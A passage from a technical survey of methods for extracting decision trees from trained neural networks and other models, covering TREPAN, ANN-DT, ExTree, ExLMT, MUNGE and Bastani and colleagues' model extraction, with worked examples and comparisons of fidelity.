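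Craven also does not report how often the network chose each action, so there is no baseline for the 89.4% fidelity. If the network continued past the next floor in 85% of situations, a tree with no tests that always answered "continue" would have a fidelity of 85%, and four tests would have added only a few points. The same 89.4% would be far more impressive if the network split its choices evenly.

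Craven examined where the tree and the network disagreed by plotting the network's estimated values of stopping and continuing for a random sample of situations. Most disagreements lay close to the line where the two values are equal. Where the values clearly differed, the tree nearly always chose the same action as the network. The tree may therefore be a better guide to the network's main policy than its fidelity suggests, because fidelity weights all disagreements equally, however close the two values are. Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", so that a tree could show where the values are nearly equal.

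Craven measured how often the tree and the network agreed in situations that arose while the network controlled the lifts. If the tree were in control, its different choices would lead to different situations, in which the two might agree less often. The measured agreement therefore doesn't establish that the tree would be a good lift controller.

### Predicting the exchange rate

The other network that Craven did not build himself predicts the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. Weigend and colleagues had trained it to forecast the size of the next day's change, but Craven used TREPAN to describe only whether the forecast was up or down. The data run from January 1985 to January 1994, with the last 216 trading days reserved for testing.

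He ran TREPAN with min_sample at 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 and with several beam widths, and kept the tree that was most faithful on validation data. He reports only that tree, so his results don't show how fidelity depends on the number of synthetic inputs. The tree has five tests and 14 conditions, while C4.5 and ID2-of-3+ produced trees with 53 to 103 tests.

The tree predicted the direction correctly on 60.6% of the test days and the network on 61.6%, a difference of two days. According to the abstract of *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article about this application, the tree and the network are equally accurate. The best tree grown directly from the data scored 59.3%, and repeating the previous day's direction scored 52.8%. With so few test days, none of the differences was significant at the 5% level.

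Fidelity was only about 80%, and the tree's first test alone achieved nearly all of this. Although the tree and the network were almost equally accurate, they disagreed on about 43 of the 216 days. Exactly one of them was right on each of those days, and the network was right on only two more days in total, so each must have been right on about half of the 43.

Craven's explanation for the lower fidelity is similar to what he found with the lifts. Many of the network's forecasts are close to zero, so small differences between days switch them between up and down. A small tree cannot reproduce all these reversals, but it can learn when the network forecasts a large move. Changes in the market could also have lowered fidelity, since the test days all come after the training days.

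To support this, Craven calculated the profit from trading on each model's forecasts. The tree's profits rose and fell much like the network's, and both models earned about ten percentage points more than the best tree grown directly from the data. This fits his explanation, because correct forecasts on days with large moves earn the most. But a few such days can account for most of the profit over 216 days, so two models could have similar profit curves and still disagree on many of the other days.

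## 1996 to 2010: ANN-DT and other ways of making artificial inputs

TREPAN draws each feature of a synthetic input separately, and on Craven's telephone task this made its trees less faithful to the network than trees grown from real examples alone. Some later methods stayed closer to real examples by altering them slightly, while others kept Craven's sampling and changed the kind of tree. Few researchers checked whether the synthetic inputs were responsible for the results, but one thesis did so on twelve datasets.

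### ANN-DT: new inputs close to real ones

*ANN-DT* (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) presented an algorithm that grows a binary decision tree from inputs interpolated between the training examples, with the network supplying the outputs. The algorithm makes no assumptions about the network's internal structure. According to *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008), the new inputs must lie near existing examples, and ANN-DT measures nearness in one of two ways.

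One is Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each feature, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Like the width of TREPAN's kernel estimates, it depends on the units. If cholesterol is in milligrams per decilitre and age is in years, a gap of 40 in cholesterol counts as much as a gap of 40 years. There is also no natural Euclidean distance between types of chest pain.

The other measure, due to Gower, suits data that mix continuous and discrete features. In its usual form, the distance between examples a and b with n features is

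$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

For a continuous feature, d_i is the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range. For a discrete feature, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't.

The heart data have thirteen features, so a mismatch in one discrete feature adds 1/13, or 0.077, to the distance. If an algorithm keeps a synthetic patient only when some real patient is within 0.05, every synthetic patient it keeps must match a real one on all eight discrete features, but each of the five continuous features can differ by up to 13% of its range. With a limit of 0.10, one discrete feature can differ as well.

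The five hospital features that are always equal in real patients stay equal under the tighter limit, but the looser one allows a synthetic patient with four "yes" values and one "no". Of the 32 possible combinations of these features, twelve are within one mismatch of a real patient, and ten of those are impossible. If the algorithm tried all 32 equally often, five in six of the patients it kept would be impossible, which is only slightly better than the fifteen in sixteen from TREPAN's global model. How well a nearness rule preserves the links between features therefore depends on the limit, and a limit tight enough to preserve them all may allow few new combinations.

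Interpolation can preserve relationships between continuous features. If two patients have each smoked for no longer than they have lived, the same is true of every point on the straight line between them, whereas drawing age and years of smoking separately could break this rule. But the line can cross a gap in the data. The midpoint between patients aged 4 and 80 is a patient aged 42, even if the hospital treats only children and the elderly. A nearness rule would discard that patient, so it works well with interpolation.

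Drawing inputs uniformly would almost never produce one near a real example. With 273 patients and thirteen features scaled from 0 to 1, at most one uniform draw in about five million falls within a Euclidean distance of 0.2 of any patient. An algorithm of this kind therefore has to start from the real examples and move outwards.

### Two ways to choose a split

ANN-DT also handles networks that output a number, such as a temperature or a yield, which Schmitz and colleagues said existing techniques could not do. Information gain needs classes, so for these networks ANN-DT borrows a criterion from CART. If a test divides a set S into subsets S_1, S_2 and so on, the weighted variance is

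$$V = \sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|S|}\,\text{Var}(S_i)$$

where Var(S_i) is the variance of the network's outputs in the subset. The best test is the one with the lowest V. Suppose that the network's outputs for six inputs are 1, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 7. Their variance is 7.33, and a test that separates the three low outputs from the three high ones reduces it to 0.22. Each leaf then predicts the average output of the inputs that reach it.

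Dancey calls this version ANN-DT(e). A second version, ANN-DT(s), first analyses the network to find which feature matters most to its output, then uses weighted variance only to choose the threshold on that feature.

A test problem that Schmitz and colleagues devised shows why one might want the second version. The quantity to predict is

$$y = \sin(4\pi\theta - \varphi) + 0.3x + 0.2\varepsilon$$

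Here θ and x lie between 0 and 1, φ takes one of two values, and ε is random noise. A fourth feature, s, has no effect. As θ runs from 0 to 1, the sine completes two cycles and averages zero, whatever the value of φ. A split on φ alone therefore leaves the average output the same on both sides and removes no variance, although φ shifts the whole curve.

To put numbers on this, assume that a network has learned the function exactly and that the two values of φ are equally common and a quarter of a cycle apart. As a simple stand-in for significance analysis, redraw one feature at random, keep the others fixed and record how far the output moves on average:

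| Feature | Variance removed by the best single split | Average change when the feature is redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.064 | 0.81 |
| φ | 0 | 0.45 |
| x | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| s | 0 | 0 |

The variance criterion rates φ as no more useful than s, but φ ranks second by its effect on the output. The best split, on θ, removes only about an eighth of the total variance of 0.51, which is consistent with the observation by Schmitz and colleagues that the error falls much only after several splits on both θ and φ. An oracle makes it possible to measure a feature's effect on the output, because one can change that feature alone and query the network again. A fixed dataset rarely contains two examples that differ in only one feature.

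### How ANN-DT compared with trees grown from data

Schmitz and colleagues report that ANN-DT compared favourably with CART in three case studies, and that the significance criterion had clear benefits in certain cases. Dancey gives figures for the sine problem, with 300 noisy training points and 1,200 test points without noise. For numerical outputs, fidelity has to mean something other than the share of identical answers, and the natural measure is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the tree accounts for. The table appears to use this scale:

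| Model | Variation in true values explained | Fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 86.1% | – |
| CART | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| M5 | 61% | 56% |
| ANN-DT(e) | 77.6% | 84% |
| ANN-DT(s) | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| ExMT(b) | 92% | 88% |

M5 grows trees from data, with a linear formula instead of a constant at each leaf. ExMT(b) is Dancey's own method for extracting such trees from a network. Dancey describes the scores as errors in the caption but as R², the share of variation explained, in the row label. Only R² is consistent with the network beating CART. He doesn't say whether he ran ANN-DT himself or copied its scores from the earlier paper.

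ANN-DT did far better than CART on this problem, and the significance criterion added 4.7 points of accuracy and 3.2 of fidelity. But ANN-DT learned from the network's outputs, which were free of the random noise, and it also had more inputs to learn from than CART did. The comparison does not include a tree grown from the 300 training points with the network's outputs, which would have separated these two effects. The noise makes up only about 7% of the variance in the training outputs, so the extra inputs may well have contributed a good deal.

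The problem also can't show whether interpolation beats TREPAN's sampling, because its four features were drawn at random and have no relationships to preserve. ExMT(b) draws each feature separately, as TREPAN does, but its slight lead may come from its linear leaves, which can follow a curve more closely than ANN-DT's constant ones. A fair test would use related features and grow the same kind of tree from each method's synthetic inputs.

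### Swapping values, filling in rules and searching for prototypes

Other researchers made the extra inputs in different ways. Leo Breiman and Nong Shang, in *Born Again Trees* (1996), wanted to replace a combination of many trees with a single readable tree. Their method makes a new input by swapping some of a real example's feature values for values from other examples.

The number of swaps controls how realistic the result is. Suppose that the method replaces each feature with probability p, and takes each replacement from a different patient chosen at random. For the five equal features, this gives:

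| Probability of replacing a feature | Impossible patients |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 94% |

At a swap rate of 100%, every value of the original patient is replaced, and the method draws from the marginal distributions as TREPAN's global model does for discrete features. At 10%, most synthetic patients are possible, but with thirteen features a quarter of them are exact copies of real ones. Swapping only uses values that real patients had, so unlike kernel estimates it needs no kernel width and does not depend on units.

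Pedro Domingos's CMM ("combined multiple models") also condenses several models into one. It learns several rule sets from the data and generates new examples inside the regions that the rules describe. The combined models then label these examples for a final round of rule learning. The learner derives a rule such as "age over 55 and cholesterol over 240" from real patients, which is a reason to expect the new examples to be somewhat realistic. However, the rule doesn't restrict the other eleven features. If a rule requires x1 and x2 to be "yes" and the method fills in x3, x4 and x5 by independent coin tosses, seven in eight of the resulting patients are impossible. TREPAN has the same problem with features that haven't been tested on the path to a node.

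Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999) used a genetic algorithm to find prototypes of a trained network's classes. The algorithm queries the network, uses its responses to pick the most promising candidates in each generation, and recombines them. The method then selects some of the prototypes and passes them to a standard tree-growing algorithm.

Prototypes may be too easy to learn from. For example, the perceptron with five true-or-false inputs from the early work on rule extraction has an output that is on for 8 of the 32 possible inputs. If the search favours the strongest responses, it will find the two inputs with x1, x2 and x3 true and x5 false, which exceed the threshold by 5, and miss the other six, which exceed it by only 1. The strongest examples of "off" have x1, x2 and x3 false and x5 true. Any one of these four features separates the prototypes perfectly, so the tree-growing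 algorithm stops after one test. Over all 32 inputs, a tree that tests only x1 agrees with the perceptron 75% of the time, and a tree that tests only x2, x3 or x5 agrees 62.5% of the time. A tree that always outputs "off" would also score 75%. A tree needs inputs from near the network's boundaries to find them, so Krishnan's method would have to keep varied prototypes. A search guided only by the network's response also does nothing to keep the prototypes close to real data.

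### ExTree: Craven's sampling with an ordinary tree

Dancey, McLean and Bandar (2004), in *Decision tree extraction from trained neural networks*, presented ExTree, an algorithm that keeps TREPAN's way of modelling inputs one feature at a time but grows an ordinary C4.5-style tree with single-feature tests. Its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on most of the benchmark datasets they tried.

ExTree differs from TREPAN in how it produces synthetic inputs. According to Dancey's thesis, ExTree refits the kernel estimates at every node, whereas TREPAN does so only after a significance test. ExTree can thus detect a link between features from a few examples, but it risks modelling a chance pattern. In its published algorithm, ExTree passes the synthetic inputs drawn at a node to that node's children and adds new ones there, whereas TREPAN draws a fresh set for each child.

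ExTree also takes its thresholds from real and synthetic inputs together. In Dancey's illustration, the ideal threshold is 0.5 and the nearest real values on either side are 0.4 and 0.8, so the midpoint is 0.6. Synthetic inputs at 0.45 and 0.6 move the midpoint to 0.525. TREPAN, as Craven describes it, would have kept the threshold at 0.6 however many inputs it drew.

Dancey first tested ExTree on the Monk's problems, three artificial puzzles about robots with six discrete features. In one, a robot belongs to the target class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. C4.5 learned from 124 robots, split on jacket colour, and then had too few examples left to find the rule about shapes. Its tree classified 76% of all robots correctly. A network learned the rule perfectly, and ExTree, with 500 extra inputs at each node, extracted a tree that agreed with the network on every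 robot.

This demonstration is striking, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Only 432 different robots are possible, and only 108 once jacket colour is fixed. ExTree's 500 draws would cover about 99% of those 108, so it came close to listing the network's answer to every possible input, which is impossible for most real problems. Every combination of features is also a valid robot, so no synthetic input could be off-support.

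### Relabelling and synthetic inputs measured separately

Twelve benchmark datasets, all but one from the same public collection, gave a harder test. Dancey ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each and compared C4.5 with four kinds of tree. All four learned from training examples that the network had relabelled. One used nothing else, and the other three added synthetic inputs equal to the number of original examples, twice that number or four times that number. The table gives their fidelity on held-out data, leaving out the setting with twice as many, where the average was 87.7%:

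| Dataset | Examples | C4.5 | Relabelled only | Equal number of synthetic inputs | Four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 625 | 77.5% | 77.4% | 80.8% | 88.1% |
| Sonar | 208 | 73.4% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 83.9% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Heart disease | 270 | 85.8% | 90.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 87.0% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Housing | 506 | 85.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
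| Labour contracts | 57 | 81.2% | 84.4% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Wine | 178 | 90.6% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Grub damage | 155 | 53.1% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| Zoo | 101 | 94.8% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| Iris | 150 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Primary tumour | 339 | 55.9% | 68.1% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| Average | | 80.5% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 88.6% |

Letting the network relabel the original examples raised average fidelity by 5.8 points over C4.5. Adding four synthetic inputs for every original example raised it by another 2.3 points, so relabelling accounted for nearly three quarters of the total improvement. Most studies in this period compared their extraction method only with C4.5, and so risked crediting the synthetic inputs with gains that came from the labels.

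The extra 2.3 points are probably real. Fidelity rose on ten datasets and fell on two, and if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. But most of the gain came from balance scale, where fidelity rose by 10.8 points, and labour contracts, where it rose by 7.9. Across the other ten datasets, it rose by less than one point on average.

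The balance scale dataset suits this kind of sampling. Its four features are the weight and distance on each side of a scale, and its 625 examples are all the combinations of five values for each feature. The features are independent by design, so a model that draws them separately does not misrepresent how they are distributed together. Labour contracts is the smallest dataset, with 57 examples, so it has the greatest shortage of data, which synthetic inputs are meant to relieve.

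By contrast, features seem to be strongly linked in the two datasets where fidelity fell. Sonar records the energy of an echo in 60 frequency bands, and neighbouring bands presumably tend to rise and fall together. Zoo describes animals, and many of their features occur together. For example, animals with feathers lay eggs and do not give milk. Dancey suggests that when features are strongly linked, synthetic inputs may raise fidelity across the whole input space but lower it in the region where real examples lie. He did not measure fidelity outside that region, so this remains a conjecture, though it agrees with Craven's explanation of the telephone results.

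Craven compared trees with the same number of tests, but Dancey let each tree grow and then pruned it, which makes his comparison weaker. With an equal number of synthetic inputs, ExTree's trees averaged 61 nodes, compared with 32 for trees grown from the relabelled data alone, and their fidelity was 1.4 points higher. Part of that gain may simply reflect the larger trees, since a tree with more leaves can copy a network more closely. Dancey doubts whether such gains are always worth the loss of readability. On an artificial problem with a curved boundary, 200 synthetic inputs raised fidelity from 84% to 94%, but the tree also grew from 9 nodes to 21.

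Average accuracy followed a similar pattern, at 74.7% for C4.5, 76.5% after relabelling and 77.6% with four times as many synthetic inputs. Dancey tested whether the versions with synthetic inputs differed significantly in accuracy from C4.5, so the tests do not show on which datasets the synthetic inputs made a reliable difference beyond the effect of relabelling.

### Logistic models at the leaves

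Even with synthetic inputs, ExTree's trees predicted a different class from their networks on more than a tenth of held-out examples on average. One cause is that a single-feature test splits the input space parallel to an axis, so a tree needs many such splits to approximate a sloped boundary. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore replaced the class at each leaf with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

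In their example for diabetes, patients with a plasma glucose level above 139 all reach one leaf, which computes

$$15.49 - 0.13\,\text{pregnancies} - 0.08\,\text{glucose} + 0.04\,\text{pressure} - 0.02\,\text{skin} - 0.13\,\text{mass} - 2.49\,\text{pedigree}$$

where "pedigree" is a score for family history. A positive total means one class, evidently "no diabetes", since higher glucose lowers the total. Take an invented patient with two pregnancies, a glucose level of 150, blood pressure of 70, a skin-fold measurement of 20, a body mass index of 32 and a pedigree of 0.5. The total is 0.23, just on the healthy side. If the glucose level were 160, it would be −0.58. For a patient with a lower body mass index, the change would come at a higher glucose level, and a tree of single-feature tests would need many nodes to express that.

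The method, ExLMT, was more accurate than both ExTree and C4.5 on all twelve datasets. According to the figures in Dancey's thesis, average fidelity rose from 87.6% for ExTree to 93.3%, with the same number of synthetic inputs. Changing the leaves therefore raised fidelity by 5.6 points, four times as much as ExTree had gained from those inputs. The trees shrank from 61 nodes to 11, although each leaf now contains a formula. Dancey and colleagues leave open whether these trees are easier to read, which is hard to judge without testing readers.

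ExLMT's fidelity scores on zoo and iris, 93.7% and 95.8%, were lower than ExTree's. They are identical to ExLMT's accuracy scores on the same datasets, so they may be a copying error. Dancey and colleagues suggest that a simple formula suited these easy problems better than a tree did. That would explain why ExLMT's trees were smaller, but not why its fidelity was lower.

The 2007 comparison does not include a version of ExLMT without synthetic inputs. A logistic regression has only one weight per feature to estimate for each class, so it may need fewer examples than a deep subtree. The synthetic inputs may well have helped ExLMT less than ExTree, but only an experiment could show whether they did.

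Dancey's method for numerical outputs leaves a similar gap. On five small real datasets, he compared M5 with ExMT(a), which chooses splits by the same criterion as M5 but learns from the network's outputs and from synthetic inputs. The table shows three of them, with the error measured against the network and expressed as a percentage of the error from always predicting the mean:

| Dataset | Examples | M5 | ExMT(a) |
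|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of sleep in mammals | 62 | 29.9% | 7.6% |
| Vineyard yields | 52 | 35.6% | 16.8% |
| Weights of fish | 158 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Relabelling and sampling changed together here too. On the sleep data, ExMT(a)'s trees had only one node, so the network's behaviour was close to a single linear formula. Fitting such a formula to the network's outputs might have been enough.

### Real inputs without known answers

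Dancey listed the sampling among the limitations of his work, because it ignores known links between features. Like Craven, he recommended using real unlabelled inputs wherever they are easy to collect. For a network that detects lies, for example, these could be film of people talking. He expected real inputs to give higher fidelity with fewer examples, but did not test this.

Ulf Johansson and Lars Niklasson tested something close to this in *Evolving Decision Trees Using Oracle Guides* (2009). Their oracle was a committee of neural networks, and they grew the trees by genetic programming, which breeds whole trees and keeps the best. They added real inputs labeled by the oracle to the training data, including the inputs on which they would later test the tree. This is legitimate when the goal is accuracy, because the true classes of the test inputs stay hidden, and someone with a batch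 of patients to diagnose has their records in advance. The trees that used the oracle's predictions were more accurate than those evolved from the training data alone.

Such a test would overstate fidelity, however, because it would score the tree on patients for whom it had already learned the oracle's answers. A fairer test would use one batch of unlabelled inputs to grow the tree and another to measure fidelity. It would also compare this tree with one grown using the same number of synthetic inputs, because real unlabelled inputs can help simply by adding more data. Johansson and Niklasson compared trees grown with and without the oracle's help, so their results support using real inputs but do not show that real inputs are better than synthetic ones.

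In the table, "none known" means that no published comparison is known to separate the synthetic inputs from the labels.

| Method | Source of the extra inputs | Do links between features survive? | Version without synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANN-DT | Interpolation near real examples | Largely, if the limit on distance is tight | None known; compared with CART |
| Born-again trees | Real examples with some values swapped | Partly; fewer swaps preserve more | None known |
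| CMM | Regions described by learned rules | Only as far as the rules capture them | None known |
| Genetic prototype search | Inputs found by querying the network | Nothing in the search protects them | None known |
| ExTree | Each feature drawn separately, refitted at each node | Only links with features already tested | Yes, on twelve datasets |
| ExLMT | Each feature drawn separately | Mostly lost | Not in the 2007 comparison |
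| Oracle guides | Real inputs labelled by the oracle | Yes | Draws no synthetic inputs |

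## 2006 to 2026: modelling features jointly instead of one at a time

On Craven's telephone task, TREPAN imitated the networks better without its synthetic inputs, probably because it drew each feature's value separately. Craven suggested using a Bayesian network instead. Later researchers mostly chose other joint models, which describe all the features together. Some also compared their trees with a tree grown from real inputs labelled by the same oracle, which most earlier studies had not done.

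### Drawing from a joint model at a node

A Bayesian network writes the probability of an input as a product with one factor per feature:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

The parents of a feature are the features it directly depends on. Among the five hospital features that are always equal, x1 could be the parent of the other four. x1 is "yes" half the time, and each of the others copies it. An algorithm that draws x1 first and then the copies produces only the two combinations that occur in reality.

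Growing a tree takes more than realistic inputs, because each node needs inputs that meet the tests on its path. If C stands for those conditions, the inputs should follow the distribution

$$p(x \mid C) = \frac{p(x)}{P(C)} \quad \text{for inputs that meet } C$$

and no others should appear. When features are independent, an algorithm can restrict each one separately, as TREPAN does for single-feature tests. In a joint model, a condition on one feature changes the distribution of the others. If the path requires x5 to be "yes", then x1 must be "yes" too, but the procedure above draws x1 before it reaches x5. Half of its draws fail the test.

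Rejection sampling, which discards inputs that fail the node's constraints C, works with any generator but needs an average of 1/P(C) draws for each input it keeps. Collecting 10,000 inputs takes about 320,000 draws at depth five of an evenly split tree, and about 100 million at a node that one input in 10,000 reaches. A Bayesian network also lets an algorithm calculate the conditional distribution directly, but this is NP-hard in general, and m-of-n tests make it harder.

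### MUNGE: swapping values between neighbours

Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, in *Model Compression* (2006), found a way to preserve links between features without fitting a probability distribution. They wanted to compress large ensembles of models into small neural networks. For synthetic inputs they compared random sampling, a naive Bayes density estimate, which treats features as independent within each group of examples, and a new algorithm called MUNGE. Bodensteiner (2020), in *Knowledge distillation*, sets out MUNGE as follows:

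1. Find each training example's nearest neighbour, after putting the continuous features on a common scale. Discrete features count as matches or mismatches.
2. Make a copy of the training inputs, without their labels.
3. Go through the copy one example and one feature at a time. With probability p, swap the value with the neighbour's. Discrete values change places exactly. For a continuous feature, each of the two examples receives a random value from a bell curve centred on the other's old value. The width of the curve is the gap between the two old values divided by a setting s.
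4. Add the altered copy to the synthetic inputs and return to step 2 with a fresh copy, until there are enough.

Suppose that two neighbouring patients are 60 and 64 years old and s is 2. Dividing the four-year gap by s gives the curves a width of two years. The first patient's new age falls between 62 and 66 about two times in three, and the second's between 58 and 62. If both patients were 60, neither age would change. Because the noise scales with the gap between neighbours, recording ages in months would make no difference, whereas it would with TREPAN's kernel estimates. Bodensteiner's pseudo-code, read literally, overwrites the first patient's age before using it to draw the second's, which would leave both patients close to 64. An implementer therefore has to save both old values before drawing.

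MUNGE swaps values between nearest neighbours, which preserves links between features that swapping between random patients would break. A patient with "yes" for all five equal features will nearly always have a nearest neighbour with the same values, because any real patient without them differs in all five. Swapping these features then changes nothing. With random partners, replacing a quarter of the values made about half of the synthetic patients impossible. MUNGE preserves these links less reliably when the data are sparse, because the nearest neighbour may be quite different.

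According to Bodensteiner, networks trained on MUNGE's inputs outperformed those trained on random inputs from the region around the data. Bucilă and colleagues used eight datasets, 100,000 synthetic inputs and student networks with 4 to 256 hidden units. Their small networks were often as accurate as the ensembles, with about a thousandth of the parameters.

However, these imitators were small neural networks, not trees, and the scores measured accuracy. A network learns from all 100,000 inputs together, whereas a tree divides them among its branches. After ten levels of even splits, each node would have about 98 inputs. MUNGE has no direct way to generate more for a particular node. An algorithm would have to either discard generated inputs that fail the tests leading to that node or run MUNGE on only the training examples that reached it, which may be very few.

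Bodensteiner later repeated the exercise on 19 tabular datasets. On all 19, the student networks made fewer errors than networks trained directly on the data. The error rate fell by one to three percentage points on twelve datasets and by 34 on one of the Monk's problems. But the students had both a teacher's labels and synthetic inputs, so these gains do not measure the effect of the synthetic inputs alone. On one dataset with over 45,000 examples, the student's error rate was still almost ten percentage points above the teacher's. Bodensteiner also mixed in some real inputs, because strong swapping can produce unrealistic inputs on which the teacher may behave strangely. A student trained to copy this behaviour may do worse on realistic inputs.

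*Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020) treats MUNGE as a few steps of Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts from a real example and repeatedly redraws one feature from its distribution given all the others. More rounds let the result move further from the training data. This method would suit tree paths of single-feature tests, because the sampler could start from examples at the node and redraw each feature only within the range the path allows. However, the paper averages its experimental results over four kinds of student model and does not single out decision trees.

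### A mixture model that can follow a path

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, chose a joint model for which drawing inputs at a node is easy. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the training data. Each component of the mixture is a cluster of inputs with its own mean and variance for every feature, and within a cluster the features are independent. With K components, d features and component weights φ_j, the density is

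$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j \prod_{i=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji})$$

where the last term is a bell curve with mean μ_ji and standard deviation σ_ji. Links between features arise because all the values of one input come from the same cluster.

Bastani and colleagues use only single-feature tests, so the path to a node limits each feature to an interval from s_i to t_i. The new weight of each cluster is proportional to its old weight times the probability that one of its members falls within all the intervals:

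$$\phi'_j \propto \phi_j \; q_{j1}\, q_{j2} \cdots q_{jd}, \qquad q_{ji} = F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i)$$

Here F_ji(v) is the share of cluster j's bell curve for feature i that lies below the value v, so q_ji is the share within the interval. To draw an input, the algorithm picks a cluster according to the new weights, then draws each feature from the part of that cluster's bell curve within the interval, so it never has to reject a draw.

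For example, suppose a mixture has two equally common clusters of patients, one with a mean age of 40 and a mean blood pressure of 120, the other with means of 70 and 150. Ages have a standard deviation of 10 in both. A test requiring an age above 60 is passed by 2.3% of the younger cluster and 84.1% of the older one. This raises the older cluster's weight from 50% to 97.4% and the mean blood pressure of the draws from 135 to 149. TREPAN's global model would keep drawing blood pressures with a mean of 135. Its local model could correct this only if enough training patients reached the node to trigger a new fit. The mixture corrects it using a single fit to all the training patients.

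The mixture also preserves some links between features that the tree has not tested. A mixture adapted to yes-or-no features needs just two clusters to represent the five equal features exactly, but ten independent groups of such features would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, clusters. The mixture also misses any link within a cluster, such as blood pressure rising with age among the older patients.

Even a small mixture has many numbers to estimate. Bastani and colleagues' main example was a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, with 404 training patients and 384 features per patient. With that many features, a mixture of two clusters requires 1,537 means, variances and weights. Bastani and colleagues named more expressive input distributions as a direction for future work.

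### What "exact" means in the exact greedy tree

The algorithm grows the tree from the top down, like CART. It measures the impurity of a region C by

$$H(C) = P(C)\left(1 - \sum_y P(f(x) = y \mid C)^2\right)$$

where f is the model to imitate. The gain of a test is the impurity of the node minus the impurities of its two children. The algorithm looks for the best test at every leaf and expands the leaf whose test has the highest gain. TREPAN, by contrast, picks a leaf by its estimated errors before it knows whether any test there would help.

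Bastani and colleagues define the exact greedy tree, T*, as the tree that this procedure would build if it could calculate all the probabilities perfectly, as though from infinitely many synthetic inputs. The real algorithm estimates them from n inputs at each step. Their theorem states that for any ε and δ above zero, some n is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}\,[\,T(x) = T^*(x)\,] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

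The proof compares the paths that inputs take through the extracted tree and T*. With enough inputs, both trees test the same features, but their thresholds can differ slightly. Only inputs between the two thresholds take a different branch. If the thresholds differ by 0.01 and the feature's density never exceeds 2, that is at most 2% of inputs. As n grows, the thresholds converge, and so do the leaf labels. The theorem assumes that the best tests don't tie exactly and that the density is bounded and continuous on a bounded range, which requires truncating the Gaussians.

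"Exact" therefore describes the tree that the greedy procedure would build without sampling error. This tree need not match the model exactly or be the best tree of its size. Suppose x1 and x2 are uniform between 0 and 1, and the model outputs "on" when x1 + 0.5x2 exceeds 0.75. If T* is limited to one test, it tests whether x1 exceeds 0.5 and agrees with the model on 87.5% of inputs. Drawing more inputs brings the extracted tree's threshold closer to 0.5 but doesn't raise fidelity above 87.5%.

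The theorem also measures agreement on inputs drawn from the fitted mixture. If the mixture generates impossible patients, T* is the tree the greedy procedure would grow for a population that includes them.

### Fidelity compared with trees grown from real inputs

The workshop version of the study, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), describes the baseline clearly. CART learned from the real training inputs, with labels from the model, and both methods had to keep their trees to 31 nodes. Labels and tree size were therefore the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the synthetic inputs. The longer paper reports the same scores where the two overlap, so it evidently used the same baseline. The last two rows of the table come from the workshop paper:

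| Dataset | Examples | Model imitated | With synthetic inputs | CART on real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | Forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | Network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | Network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | Network | 0.842 | 0.820 |
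| Wine origin | 178 | Forest | 0.938 | 0.890 |
| Wine origin | 178 | Network | 0.913 | 0.905 |

These are F1 scores on held-out data, computed against the model's answers instead of the true labels. For two classes, F1 is twice the number of positives that the tree and the model share, divided by the sum of the positives each gives. This differs from fidelity measured as the share of cases on which the two agree. Suppose the model puts 20 of 174 patients at high risk, the tree puts 18 at high risk, and 15 patients are in both groups. F1 is then 30/38, or 0.79, although the tree and the model agree on 95% of patients.

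The trees grown with synthetic inputs scored higher in every row of the table. They also did better on all four regression comparisons and on three control tasks. For example, the error in imitating a forest that predicts students' grades fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of the gains were small. The largest gain in the table was on the smallest dataset, where real examples are scarcest, but the test score there depends on very few patients.

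A small difference in fidelity can still have large consequences for a controller, because a few disagreements in critical situations can matter more than many elsewhere. On cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the tree grown with synthetic inputs agreed with the original controller on 86.8% of test situations, and the CART tree on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart themselves, the tree grown with synthetic inputs earned an estimated reward of 190 out of 200, and the CART tree only 35.6.

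Bastani and colleagues also compared their method with a version of born-again trees on the diabetes forest and cart-pole. Both methods drew inputs from the same Gaussian mixture, but the born-again version used rejection sampling, so few new inputs reached the deeper nodes. The trees built with conditional sampling were more faithful at every size tested. Since the mixture was the same, this advantage probably came from drawing enough inputs at each node.

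Surprisingly, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree assigned low risk to those with any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in both the forest and the patient data, so the synthetic patients had not created it. A physician suggested that people with these diagnoses had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes.

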